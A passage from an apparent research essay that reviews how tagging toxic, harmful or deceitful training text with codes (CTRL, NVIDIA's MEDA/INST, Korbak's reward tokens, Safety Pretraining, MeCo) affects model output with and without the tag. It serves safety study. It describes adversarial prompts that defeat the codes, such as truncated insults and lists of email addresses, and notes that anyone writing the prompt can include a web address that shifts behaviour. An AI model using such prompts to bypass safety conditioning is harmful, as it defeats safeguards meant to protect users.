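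Both rows come from the same network, which was trained on all 140 GB, including web pages and Reddit, and only the code differed. Gehman and colleagues, who were surprised by the result, mistakenly described the Wikipedia version as trained only on Wikipedia. The result therefore shows that, in this test, the Wikipedia code was poor at keeping out what the model had learned from other text.

Once the code is fixed, Bayes' rule gives the other domains no weight. Given the Wikipedia code and an insult, a perfect learner would continue as Wikipedia does, perhaps treating the insult as part of a quotation, and some of its continuations would also be toxic. But few Wikipedia passages open with an insult, so the network has few examples to learn from, and its continuations probably draw on domains where such openings are common. Without a code, CTRL would have even less information favouring a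 non-toxic continuation.

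## Toxicity labels on part of the training data

None of the experiments with CTRL left out the code. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) put toxicity codes on part of a corpus, pretrained models on it, and gave each model the same prompts with and without a code. They wanted a model that wrote less toxic text but could still recognise toxicity, much as the proposals to tag AI misbehaviour aim for a model that knows about deceit without practising it.

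The corpus combined fifteen datasets. Most of the text came from web pages, and the rest included books, scientific papers and program code. The researchers split the corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective API. Samples that scored 0.5 or more counted as toxic, and only those below 0.1 were eligible for the non-toxic code. The researchers left samples between these thresholds unchanged.

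The experiment used two kinds of code. MEDA (metadata augmentation) puts a toxicity score in front of the sample. The score is "toxicity: 0.5" for every toxic sample, even if its original score was 0.8, and "toxicity: 0.1" for every clean one. INST (instruction augmentation) uses a sentence such as "This is a toxic post. Post:" or "This is a non-toxic post. Post:", chosen at random from three wordings for each class.

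| Samples, by toxicity score | Share of the corpus | Coded under MEDA | Coded under INST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 4.14% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 61.27% | none | none |
| Below 0.1 | 34.59% | 50% | 90% |

Prabhumoye and colleagues deliberately left the code off one toxic sample in ten. They expected the model to generalise better if it saw toxic text both with and without the code. A developer who wanted the model to produce toxic text only when given the code would see those samples as training it to produce such text without the code.

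### Results with and without the code

For each model size, the researchers also trained a baseline on the same corpus without codes, and a "filtered" model on a corpus where other samples replaced all the toxic ones. The test used all of the roughly 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. The table gives the toxicity probability.

| Parameters and training samples | Baseline | Filtered | INST, no code | INST, non-toxic code |
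|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million, 96 million samples | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 357 million, 150 million samples | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion, 96 million samples | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion, 150 million samples | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion, 150 million samples | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The 0.15 in the third row is probably a typo for 0.14, since the paper also reports a 62.7% drop from the baseline. MEDA's results were similar, at 0.31 to 0.34 without a code and 0.16 to 0.18 with the non-toxic code.

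INST cut the toxicity probability by 59% to 70% when the non-toxic code was placed before the prompt, but by only 5% to 13% when it was missing. Without the code, INST did worse than the filtered model in every row.

These models responded to the code far more strongly than the GPT-2 model that Gehman and colleagues trained further with a "nontoxic" token. But INST's codes are plain English, so a model trained without them might also write more politely after the sentence "This is a non-toxic post". Prabhumoye and colleagues didn't try the sentence on their baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from training with codes.

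They never tested the toxic code either, because they only wanted to steer the model away from toxic text. They say this code would make the model write toxic text, but they give no figure. So the four-way test has no result for the toxic code, and we only know what the opposite code does.

Perspective API was used both to select which samples got a code and to score the results. A model can therefore do well on this test by learning to match that classifier's toxicity ratings, including the biased ones.

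### What the odds formula predicts

INST left 10% of the toxic samples and about 68% of all other samples without a code. By the odds formula, a missing code should therefore divide the odds that a text is toxic by 6.75. Toxic samples were 4.14% of the whole corpus but 0.64% of its uncoded part.

Suppose a model trained without codes assigns a 50% probability that a prompt comes from a toxic sample. A perfect learner trained on the INST corpus would assign 13%. For a cruder prompt, where the first model assigns 91%, the second would assign about 60%. Even a perfect learner would therefore show some leakage on toxic prompts, though much less than a model trained without codes.

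The measured fall for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, from 0.37 to 0.34, is much smaller than a factor of 6.75, but the two figures measure different things. The formula gives the odds that a text belongs to the toxic samples, while the test gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Because one toxic continuation is enough for a prompt to count, the test misses much of any improvement on the prompts most likely to lead to toxic text.

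Prabhumoye and colleagues also pool their results for toxic and harmless prompts and give no separate figures for the toxic ones. Only 22% of the prompts are toxic, and these are the ones that resemble the coded domain. A pooled fall of three percentage points could mean a fall of 14 points on the toxic prompts alone or four points on the harmless prompts alone. The study therefore can't show whether a missing code reduced leakage on prompts that resembled the coded text.

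With the code present, toxic prompts led to toxic text at most about 68% of the time for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 50% for the 8.3-billion one. If they had done so more often, the pooled figures would be higher, even if harmless prompts never led to toxic text.

Another NVIDIA team, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), reported separate results for toxic and other prompts in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*. Their models were the same sizes and were trained on the same corpus, but without codes. The 1.3-billion-parameter model had a toxicity probability of 90% on toxic prompts and 51% on the others. Its pooled figure was 59%, compared with the 37% that Prabhumoye and colleagues report for their baseline, though both teams used the same prompts and the same measure. Changes in Perspective API over time may explain part of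 the gap, but with a gap this large, figures from one paper can't be used to fill in results missing from the other.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the missing split would show a larger improvement on harmless prompts than on toxic ones. They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter model on non-toxic text it had generated. The toxicity probability fell from 51% to 28% on harmless prompts, but only from 90% to 75% on toxic ones. Part of this difference comes from the measure. If we assume that every continuation has the same chance of being toxic, that chance fell by a little over half on harmless prompts and by about two fifths on toxic ones. This is only a hint, because the fine-tuning didn't use codes, but a small pooled improvement could easily come mostly from harmless prompts.

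### The filtered model as a yardstick

The filtered model is a fairer comparison because it was tested on the same prompts with the same measure. It had no toxic samples in training but still produced toxic text for 30% of prompts, compared with 37% for the baseline. Most of the toxicity in this test therefore doesn't depend on the samples that could have received the toxic code.

One likely reason is that the codes labelled long samples, while the test scored continuations of at most 20 tokens. A 2,000-token sample can contain several insults and still score below 0.5. Prabhumoye and colleagues checked ten documents to see how length affects the score. The five longer than 5,000 characters all scored higher on average when cut into 2,000-character pieces than when scored whole, and one rose from 0.09 to 0.21. The codes covered 90% of toxic samples, but probably a much smaller share of toxic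 sentences.

Stricter filtering supports the same conclusion. The researchers lowered the filtering threshold for the smallest model, again replacing the samples they removed. The toxicity probability fell from 0.29 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.25 at 0.4 and 0.23 at 0.35. Samples that counted as neither toxic nor clean evidently contributed a good deal to the toxicity, and INST never added a code to any of them. A developer who tags whole documents for AI deceit could have the same problem with a long novel that contains one deceitful scene.

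We can use the filtered model to estimate how well INST should have done without a code. If the toxic samples' contribution to the score is proportional to their share of the text, cutting that share from 4.14% to 0.64% should give about 85% of the improvement from filtering. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model with 96 million samples, the predicted toxicity probability is 0.31. The observed probability was 0.34, so INST achieved roughly half of the improvement from filtering. The smallest models achieved just over a third, and the 8.3-billion-parameter model about two thirds.

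Larger networks may be better at using a missing code as evidence, but this trend is based on five models, with one published figure for each.

The shortfall may reflect the mix of uncoded text rather than added leakage. INST put codes on 90% of the cleanest samples as well as 90% of the toxic ones, so the ratio of toxic to very clean text was the same among uncoded samples as in the whole corpus. The middle group made up 94% of the uncoded text. A perfect learner would continue an uncoded prompt in the style of that group, which is slightly more toxic than the filtered corpus as a whole.

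### Coding more or less of the clean text

Further runs help distinguish between these explanations by varying the share of clean samples that had the non-toxic code. This share was 90% in standard INST, 11% in INST-11 and 50% in INST-50. For MEDA, the standard share was 50%, and other versions used 11% and 90%. In every version, 90% of toxic samples had their code.

The next table shows how far the toxicity probability fell below the baseline, in per cent, for each share of clean samples coded.

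| Series | With code: 11% | 50% | 90% | Without code: 11% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INST, 357 million, 96 million samples | 37 | 55 | 59 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| INST, 357 million, 150 million samples | 27 | 48 | 60 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| INST, 1.3 billion, 96 million samples | 60 | 61 | 63 | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| INST, 1.3 billion, 150 million samples | 51 | 58 | 64 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| MEDA, 357 million, 96 million samples | 44 | 50 | 60 | 9 | 13 | 8 |

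Labelling more of the training data strengthened the effect of the non-toxic code in all five series. The gain was large for the small models, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model with 96 million samples already showed almost the full effect with 11% of the data labelled. Its rounded probabilities were nearly the same at all three settings (0.15, 0.14 and 0.15).

Without the code, the results show no steady trend. The formula predicts slightly more leakage as the developer codes more clean text, because a missing code is then weaker evidence about whether a text is toxic. The formula divides the odds of toxicity by 9.6 when 11% of clean samples are coded, by 8.2 at 50% and by 6.75 at 90%. In four of the five series, the reduction was smaller at 90% than at 11%, but only by a few percentage points. For the small model, INST-11 gave a reduction of 12% after 96 million samples and 4% after 150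 million. These two similar runs differ too much for the table to confirm such a small predicted effect.

INST-11 is the best version for detecting added leakage, because its uncoded text was almost the same as the filtered corpus. About a third of that text was very clean, and less than 0.5% was toxic. By the same proportional estimate as before, INST-11 should have achieved almost 90% of the filter's improvement. It achieved between 64% and 71% in three of the four series, and 24% in the fourth. This suggests that the models learned something from the coded toxic text that carried over to prompts without a code. The evidence is weak, because the gap is only about two percentage points of toxicity probability for most of these models. The pooled figures also don't show how much leaked on the toxic prompts specifically.

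Prabhumoye and colleagues concluded from the INST runs that it is better to add the non-toxic code to more clean samples. They based this on an average over eleven tasks, which included toxicity scores measured with that code in the prompt. This is a reasonable basis if the code will always be present, but a developer worried about prompts without the code would have no reason to prefer the 90% setting.

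Such a developer would care most about the share of toxic samples with a code, which none of these runs changed. Raising that share from 90% to 99% in the standard INST corpus would divide the odds by 67.5 instead of 6.75. An experiment that varied the share and reported results for toxic prompts separately would directly test the theory.

### Whether codes preserve more knowledge than filtering

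Some leakage would be acceptable if codes let a model keep knowledge that filtering removes, but the NVIDIA study offers little evidence that they do. It tested whether models could recognise offensive or insulting text after 32 examples in the prompt. Averaged over the four smaller configurations, the filtered models improved on the baseline by 2.5%, MEDA by 1.4% and INST by 1.3%. At 8.3 billion parameters, INST was slightly ahead, gaining 12.7% against at most 11.7% for filtering (the paper gives 11.5%).

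Removing whole toxic documents without replacing them did make a model 8% worse than its own baseline at recognising offensive text, and it lowered the model's toxicity probability by less than 5%. The amount of replacement text, or the choice between samples and documents, seems to have mattered more than the choice between codes and filtering. The sample filter also kept everything that scored below 0.5, so the filtered models still saw plenty of mildly offensive text. A filter that removed nearly all discussion of deceitful AI would be a harsher test.

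*Safety Pretraining* reports a case where filtering made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Its 1.7-billion-parameter models were instruction-tuned and then trained further on mathematics problems. Afterwards, harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time with a model pretrained on unfiltered text and 43.8% with one pretrained only on the text rated safest. This test measures whether an assistant complies with harmful requests, whereas the NVIDIA test measures how a model continues a sentence, so both results can be right.

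The same work compared a harm tag in pretraining with one introduced only during instruction tuning. After the mathematics training, the success rates were about 8% with the pretraining tag and 30% with the later one. That fits with the NVIDIA models responding much more strongly to their codes than the model that Gehman and colleagues trained further. But the 8% model had also learned from rewritten harmful texts, refusals and moral lessons, so the difference can't be attributed to the early tag alone.

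### PaLM 2 and a later retest

Google used toxicity codes in PaLM 2, a large language model from 2023. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reviewed what the developers of several leading models had disclosed about their training data. It reports that the PaLM 2 team identified toxic text with Perspective API and handled it with control tokens, but did not give enough detail for anyone to reproduce the method. For example, the team did not disclose the score threshold or whether it scored whole documents or shorter passages. The NVIDIA results show that both affect how much toxic text goes unlabelled.

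In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained their own versions of MEDA and INST, using a model with about a billion parameters, as baselines for a different method. That method adds toxic forum posts to the training data and then steers the model's internal activations. Like the NVIDIA team, they never used the toxic code. They also reported no results without a code, so their experiment provides no direct evidence about whether leakage occurs. No later study appears to have repeated the NVIDIA comparison with and without the code.

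Their results do give evidence about how reliable the non-toxic code is. They rated the toxicity of continuations on a scale from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about minority groups.

| Model and prompt | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Clean web text, no instruction | 31.2 | 41.4 |
| Clean web text, plain request to be respectful | 31.0 | 32.1 |
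| MEDA with its non-toxic code | 28.3 | 22.0 |
| INST with its non-toxic code | 30.1 | 19.0 |

On ToxiGen, INST's code cut the toxicity score by more than half, though a plain request to a model without codes produced about two fifths of that reduction. On RealToxicityPrompts, where the NVIDIA team had seen falls of around 60%, INST's code made almost no difference. Li and colleagues trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, whereas the shortest NVIDIA runs used about 190 billion, so their models may have had too little training with the codes. The two teams also used different toxicity scores, so the sizes of their effects are hard to compare.

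## Reward tokens on every sentence

The NVIDIA team labelled whole samples of 2,000 tokens, while Korbak and colleagues labelled individual sentences, or individual lines of program code. Their method, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" token before each one. They found that this worked substantially better than one token per document.

The experiment dates from 2023 and used models with 124 million parameters, the same size as the smallest GPT-2. Its details still matter because Dearnaley's proposal to tag deceit builds on it, and because the experiment's results provide less evidence about leakage than they seem to.

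### How conditional training works

The method has four steps:

1. A reward function, usually an automatic classifier, scores each sentence.
2. Sentences that reach a threshold get the "good" token, and all others get the "bad" token.
3. The model trains on the labelled text with the ordinary next-token objective.
4. To generate text, the software starts the model from a "good" token.

For a document made up of sentences u₁ to uₙ with tokens c₁ to cₙ, training maximises

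log p(c₁, u₁, …, cₙ, uₙ) = Σ [log p(cᵢ | c₁, u₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, uᵢ₋₁) + log p(uᵢ | c₁, u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)]

The term for uᵢ trains the model to write a sentence that fits its reward token. The term for cᵢ trains it to predict the next reward token from the text so far, and this matters for leakage.

The researchers applied the method to three tasks, with 3.32 billion tokens of training text for each.

| Task | What the score measures | Training text |
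|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Detoxify's probability that a text is toxic | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection |
| Personal information | Names, email addresses and similar details per character | Documents from the same collection |
| Python style | Breaches of PEP 8, the standard style guide, per character | 1.5 million Python files |

In an online discussion of the paper, Korbak and colleagues said that for toxicity they marked only about the safest 5% of sentences "good" and the rest "bad". The "bad" token therefore mostly marks ordinary text.

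*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes the method as training a model to imitate internet text conditioned on alignment scores. In the toxicity task, a "good" token conditions the model to imitate the least toxic twentieth of that text. Dearnaley's scheme instead tags only the deceitful passages. A model can be very good at imitating the least toxic sentences and still produce the most toxic ones without their token.

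### Low toxicity after a "good" token

In the main test, each model wrote samples of 10 to 128 tokens. Average toxicity was 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for conditional training, about thirteen times lower. Conditional training also did better than the four other methods tested for using the reward scores. Filtering, one of those four, came second on toxicity.

The paper calls these samples unconditional because they had no text prompt, but the conditional model still started each one from a "good" token. The researchers report no toxicity score for the conditional model without this token.

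They also give no figure for the "bad" token, saying only that models tend to write toxic text after it. A rough calculation suggests the effect should be small when there is no other prompt. If the "good" 5% of the text has an average toxicity of 0.0011 and the whole corpus averages 0.0141, the other 95% averages about 0.0148. A model that learned this data perfectly would then be barely more toxic after "bad" than an ordinary model. Because the "bad" label covers 95% of the text, even a full four-way test would reveal little about whether a code can confine toxic text.

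Starting the reward tokens earlier in pretraining helped. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with tokens throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with tokens only in the last half, and 0.0023 with tokens only in the last tenth.

The researchers fine-tuned the toxicity models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, to compare their general abilities. The average score was 72.1 after ordinary pretraining, 71.4 after conditional training and 71.0 after filtering. Repeated runs varied by about half a point, so the gap between conditional training and filtering is weak evidence of a real difference. On a test of writing working Python programs, filtering did as well as or better than conditional training.

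### The model can predict its own next label

In CTRL's training data, the domain code appears once, at the start of each sequence. In conditional training, the tokens recur throughout a document, and at the end of each sentence the model predicts whether "good" or "bad" comes next. That prediction is the posterior over codes, p(c | x), and a developer can read it directly.

If the software doesn't intervene, the model draws a token according to those probabilities and then writes a sentence to match. Averaged over many samples, the output is exactly the mixture that the formula for a missing code predicts. An insult in the prompt makes "bad" more probable, which in turn makes another insult more probable. In the toxicity task, the model would draw "bad" most of the time even in an article about cooking, because 95% of training sentences had that token.

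Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the probability of "bad" to zero at every step. For Python style, they let the model generate new "good" tokens before each line and deleted them afterwards. For toxicity and personal information, they blocked "good" as well, so neither token could appear after the first one. They report no scores from sampling with both tokens allowed, so how much the blocking contributed is unknown.

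Blocking both tokens meant that only the first sentence of a sample had its own token. Any later sentences are the study's closest test of a missing code, although the opening "good" token was still in the model's context. Whole samples averaged 0.0011, so a clean first sentence may have been enough to keep the later ones clean.

Many samples may also have had no later sentences. The average training document was about 1,700 tokens long, or perhaps 70 sentences, so a document ended after about 1.4% of sentences. A sentence without a token followed about 1% of the time, because the researchers had left the token off one sentence in a hundred. With both tokens blocked, the model's main options at the end of a sentence were to end the document or to start a sentence without a token. It may well have ended the document there in more than half of cases.

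Blocking the "bad" token also prevents only one cause of bad behaviour. One reader of Korbak and colleagues' post suggested deleting the token from a model before release, so that users couldn't easily supply it to get toxic text. Toxic words could still follow other toxic words, because deleting the token doesn't change the probabilities of those words.

### Prompts chosen to defeat the code

The researchers tested this by using OpenAI's InstructGPT as an automated adversary to search for prompts that led to bad output. Each search started with a pool of prompts, which for toxicity came from the "challenging" subset of RealToxicityPrompts. In each round, the researchers scored every new prompt by the average score of 512 responses to it. They then picked four prompts, favouring those with high scores, and asked InstructGPT for similar ones. Each search ran for ten rounds, and they repeated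 it ten times for each model and task.

This test favoured the conditional model, because each prompt came after a "good" token and the software blocked the "bad" token throughout the response. On toxicity and personal information, the model's average score after ten rounds was still up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's, and much lower than the ordinary model's score after one round.

But the scores kept rising from round to round for every method that used reward scores, with no clear plateau after ten rounds. The search was also weak by current standards, because a 2022 model wrote the prompts and had only ten rounds to improve them.

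The worst prompts the search found are more informative than the averages. The table gives the average response score for the most effective prompt listed for each model.

| Task | Ordinary pretraining | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

For toxicity, the conditional model's advantage shrank from a factor of thirteen without a prompt to a factor of six with one. Some of this drop is a ceiling effect, because the ordinary model's score can't go above 1. Still, the conditional model's score of 0.16 with a prompt is about 145 times its score with the "good" token alone, so a prompt's content can greatly increase toxicity even when the code is meant to reduce it.

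The three worst prompts for the ordinary model were complete insults. The three worst for the conditional model included insults that break off partway, such as one ending in "you dirty", where almost any natural next word is offensive. Six examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they point to a weakness in Dearnaley's scheme. Banning the opening tag stops the model from starting a deceitful passage itself, but a prompt can start one for it.

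This conflict is clearest in the prompts for personal information. The most effective prompts for the conditional model were lists of five email addresses, which the model continued with more personal details. In this task, a sentence got the "good" token only if the detector found no personal information in it, so sentences like these could not have had that token in training. CTRL's ratings failed in a similar way when the prompt contradicted them.

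The higher score doesn't mean that the tokens made the model worse, because InstructGPT searched for prompts separately for each model, and the ordinary model might have scored just as badly on the email lists. The Python scores are even harder to interpret because they cover the prompt as well as the response. The conditional model's worst prompt put ten assignments on one line, which already breaks the style guide many times.

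Unlikelihood training was far more robust on toxicity. It directly lowers the probability of each token in a low-scoring sentence and uses no codes, so it avoids the problem of a missing code. The worst prompt listed for that model scored only 0.008. Korbak and colleagues confirmed its robustness on a fixed set of challenging RealToxicityPrompts, and their appendix graphs the average scores. But the method lost some of the learning that codes are meant to preserve, reducing the GLUE average from 72.1 to 68.8, and it was the least robust of all on personal information.

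The test on fixed prompts doesn't measure how the models behave without a code either. A configuration file on Hugging Face gives the settings for one of the models that got its tokens halfway through training. The software placed "good" between each toxic prompt and its continuation, and blocked both tokens within the continuation. If the other conditional models had the same settings, they also had a code before each continuation, though not before the prompt. This placement would favour the code, since it would be the last token before the model's output.

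### Text without any tokens

Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by how closely a model's predictions matched text written by GPT-3. That text has no reward tokens between its sentences, and they conjectured that this might worsen the match because a model trained with a token on every sentence had seen nothing like it. Leaving the token off a random 1% of training sentences slightly improved the match and did almost no harm to the reward scores. However, those scores came from samples that started with the "good" token, so they didn't measure how the model behaves without it.

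According to the odds formula, that 1% also determines what a perfect learner should do when the code is missing. The researchers chose the sentences at random, so 99% of toxic sentences and 99% of clean ones had tokens. The formula therefore predicts the same toxicity as for a model trained without tokens, which for unprompted text is about 0.0141 rather than 0.0011. If the researchers had left tokens off only the "good" sentences, the model would have become more familiar with uncoded text without learning to continue it with toxic text.

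A real uncoded prompt may still be unfamiliar to the model. In training, an uncoded sentence nearly always had coded neighbours, and three uncoded sentences in a row would occur about once in a million times. A model given a paragraph without tokens is therefore close to the position of CTRL, whose behaviour without a control code cannot be predicted from probability theory.

Korbak and colleagues released their trained models, including the ordinary and conditional ones, so anyone could test both on the same toxic prompts without tokens. One run should let the conditional model generate its own tokens. If it wrote "bad" and then an insult, a developer could block that token. If it wrote the insult with both tokens blocked, it would have produced the behaviour from the content alone.

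### A tag scattered through unsafe text

*Safety Pretraining* also uses self-labelling. Maini and colleagues inserted a harmfulness tag at random positions in unsafe segments only. They tried tags amounting to 3%, 5% and 10% of a segment's length, and chose 5% because it gave the lowest rate of harmful answers.

Unlike a code at the start of a text, this tag appears at random positions, so the model is trained to continue the openings of many unsafe segments before any tag appears. If each position has an independent 5% chance of a tag, about 36% of unsafe segments have none in their first 20 tokens, and about 0.6% have none in their first 100. A short prompt without a tag is therefore weak evidence that the text is safe, even if the classifier caught every unsafe segment.

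The tag is better suited to detection. A perfect learner would assign the tag a probability of about 5% in text that is certainly unsafe and zero in text that is certainly safe. A predicted probability of 4% would therefore correspond to an estimated chance of about 80% that the text is unsafe.

The generation method, Safe Beam Search, uses these predictions to choose between continuations. It keeps several partial texts at once and repeats the following steps:

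1. Extend each partial text with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended text, compute the probability that the harmfulness tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest probabilities.
4. Keep the most likely texts from the remaining half.

The search always discards half of the candidates, however safe or unsafe they are. If a prompt makes nearly every continuation harmful, most of the half it keeps will be harmful too. The method can find a safe continuation if the candidates include one, but it has no threshold at which it stops and refuses.

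Maini and colleagues tested the pretrained models before instruction tuning, using harmful requests rewritten as openings for the model to complete. The model with standard pretraining produced harmful completions 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the model with safety pretraining. The safety-pretrained model's rate was much lower than the standard model's both with and without Safe Beam Search.

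The test used untagged prompts that resembled the tagged unsafe text, which is the case of interest for leakage. The 11% rate would be encouraging if the tag had caused the fall, but the added safety texts may have caused it instead, and the test did not include a model trained the same way without the tag.

A comparison made after the mathematics training comes closer to isolating the tag's effect. Harmful requests succeeded 20.0% of the time for a model trained with all the added texts but no tag, compared with about 8% for the tagged model. However, the tagged model had also seen some tagged examples during instruction tuning, so pretraining wasn't the only difference. Maini and colleagues describe no tests with the tag in the prompt, so we can't tell from their results how much more harmful the output would have been with it.

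## Web addresses as codes, removed at the end of training

Developers already have a web address for nearly every page they collect, so using addresses as codes doesn't require a classifier to score every sentence, as reward tokens do. Gao and colleagues, at Princeton, put web addresses in front of documents to make pretraining more efficient, not to confine bad behaviour. Their work is relevant to leakage because they trained several models with codes and then tested them without any.

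They call the method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". It has two stages:

1. For the first 90% of training, every document follows a line with its domain name. The address stays out of the training objective, because training on it slightly lowered test scores in early trials.
2. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the model trains on new documents from the same corpus without addresses. Nothing else about the training changes.

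In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. They tested the models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and common sense, with five worked examples in each prompt and no web address. MeCo averaged 56.7 and standard training averaged 55.7. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

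The gain was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.6 points for models with 3 billion and 8 billion. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of standard training on three different sets of text, and the averages ranged from 55.5 to 55.7. This estimate leaves out any variation from the first nine tenths, so the smallest gain could easily be due to chance.

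### Four ways to mix coded and uncoded text

The experiment most relevant to leakage compared MeCo with three other ways of arranging the training text. The researchers again tested every model without addresses. The table gives the ten-task average and four of the individual scores.

| Training text | Average | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never an address | 55.7 | 64.8 | 42.7 | 75.1 | 35.2 |
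| Always an address | 50.3 | 37.2 | 28.8 | 72.4 | 41.0 |
| Address on 90%, mixed throughout | 56.4 | 63.7 | 43.1 | 72.5 | 39.9 |
| Address on the first 90%, then none (MeCo) | 56.7 | 63.8 | 44.1 | 75.7 | 38.5 |

The model that always had an address in training lost more than five points on average when the address was missing. CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge account for about three quarters of the loss, while ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions like ARC-Challenge, fell by less than three points. This suggests that the model had learned much of the material but couldn't apply it well to an unfamiliar kind of prompt. Testing the same model with an address in front of the questions would check this, but Gao and colleagues don't report that score.

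The 50.3 result is not evidence that codes keep the labelled behaviour from appearing when the code is missing, because none of the ten tests would detect whether the model still continues an abusive forum thread with more abuse.

Both arrangements that restored the scores left the address off a representative sample of the corpus, so the odds formula predicts the same amount of leakage as for a model trained without addresses. For example, Reddit supplied 0.063% of the documents in this corpus. If a prompt is 1,000 times as probable on Reddit as elsewhere, it has about a 39% chance of coming from Reddit, whether or not the developer used MeCo.

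One result fits this prediction. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text, was 13.3 for MeCo and 13.2 for standard training. If the researchers measured it without addresses, as seems likely, the two models predict uncoded web text about equally well. But forum text is a small part of the web, so a change in how the models continue it would barely affect the average.

Of the ten tasks, TruthfulQA comes closest to testing for unwanted behaviour. It checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so it is the only one where imitating what people write online lowers the score. All three models trained with addresses beat the standard model on it, which could mean that they still associated some misconceptions with the sites they came from.

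There are two reasons to doubt this. The standard model scored 39.1 after only 16 billion tokens and its score fell as training went on, so a high score can reflect a weaker model. MeCo also scored 0.2 to 1.7 points below the standard model at three other sizes (600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters).

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) casts some doubt on the cooldown itself. The researchers trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. MeCo averaged 46.7, the same as standard training, while a random mixture with addresses on 90% of documents reached 47.8. The researchers couldn't reproduce MeCo's gain, and suggest that differences in data, models and test software may explain why. Their mixture helped only when the prompt contained worked examples, in line with what *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for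 Language Model Pre-Training?* found about prompt length.

### Addresses still work after the cooldown

The cooldown lets a model work without addresses, but the model still responds to them. Gao and colleagues put two real addresses before test questions, this time without worked examples. One was for 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, and the other was for Fact Monster, a trivia site.

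| Address before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 43.2 | 69.6 |
| 4chan | 53.6 | 47.8 | 41.1 | 66.7 |
| Fact Monster | 60.9 | 52.4 | 45.7 | 70.7 |

The trivia address raised the CommonsenseQA score by more than six points, and the 4chan address lowered all four scores slightly. In a separate test with worked examples, the researchers made up a suitable address for each task, such as a quiz site that doesn't exist. These addresses raised MeCo's average from 56.7 to 57.2 and the standard model's only from 55.7 to 55.8. Most of the effect therefore comes from training with addresses, since the same addresses barely changed the standard model's score.

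The codes still affected the model's output after it trained on sixteen billion tokens of text without them. Anyone who writes the prompt can include a web address, so this persistence is a drawback for a developer who wants to make bad behaviour inaccessible.

A Wikipedia address, used as the whole prompt, also lowered the average toxicity of text from both the standard model and MeCo. The effect was larger for MeCo, whose score with the address was several times lower than the standard model's without it. Because the standard model improved too, part of the effect must come from the ordinary meaning of the address. The experiment didn't include toxic prompts. In CTRL, a prompt of about twelve tokens removed most of the Wikipedia code's advantage, and MeCo may have the same weakness.

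An argument by Castillo and colleagues helps explain why a prompt can so easily outweigh a code. In training, the most that a code F can improve the prediction of a continuation Y, given the preceding text C, is the conditional mutual information

I(Y; F | C)

At the start of a forum thread, the web address adds a lot of information about Y that the text doesn't already give. Several paragraphs later it adds almost nothing, because the thread makes the source obvious. The model then gains little in training from relying on the address rather than the text.

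Castillo and colleagues increased this quantity by splicing together segments of different documents, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next. Their 3-billion-parameter model kept following its codes under adversarial prompts that caused the comparison models to fail. It also had a separate input for codes, so splicing may only partly explain the result. A developer could still splice training text for a model without that input, for instance by following the opening of a deceitful story with an untagged honest ending.

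### Random strings work as well as real names

To test whether a model needs the meaning of domain names in training, Gao and colleagues replaced each name with a random string, using the same string for every document from that domain. The average was again 56.7.

They also tried other labels:

| Label before each document | Average |
|---|---|
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Random string for each domain | 56.7 |
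| Full address of the page | 56.8 |
| Topic of a few words, written by another model | 56.6 |
| Name for the most common 0.2% of domains, "unknown" for the rest | 56.4 |
| Last part of the domain name only, such as "org" | 56.2 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents. They suggest that the model may learn which groups are most useful and give them priority, or that it may form a better-organised representation of the corpus. Their experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations.

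If grouping is enough, a developer can label AI deceit with a random string. An ordinary prompt is very unlikely to contain that string by accident, whereas a news article can easily mention 4chan. But the string is only useful to the model once the model has learned what the documents in the group have in common, and a prompt that resembles those documents has many of the same features even without the string. A random string therefore makes accidental use of the code less likely but doesn't prevent leakage from similar content.

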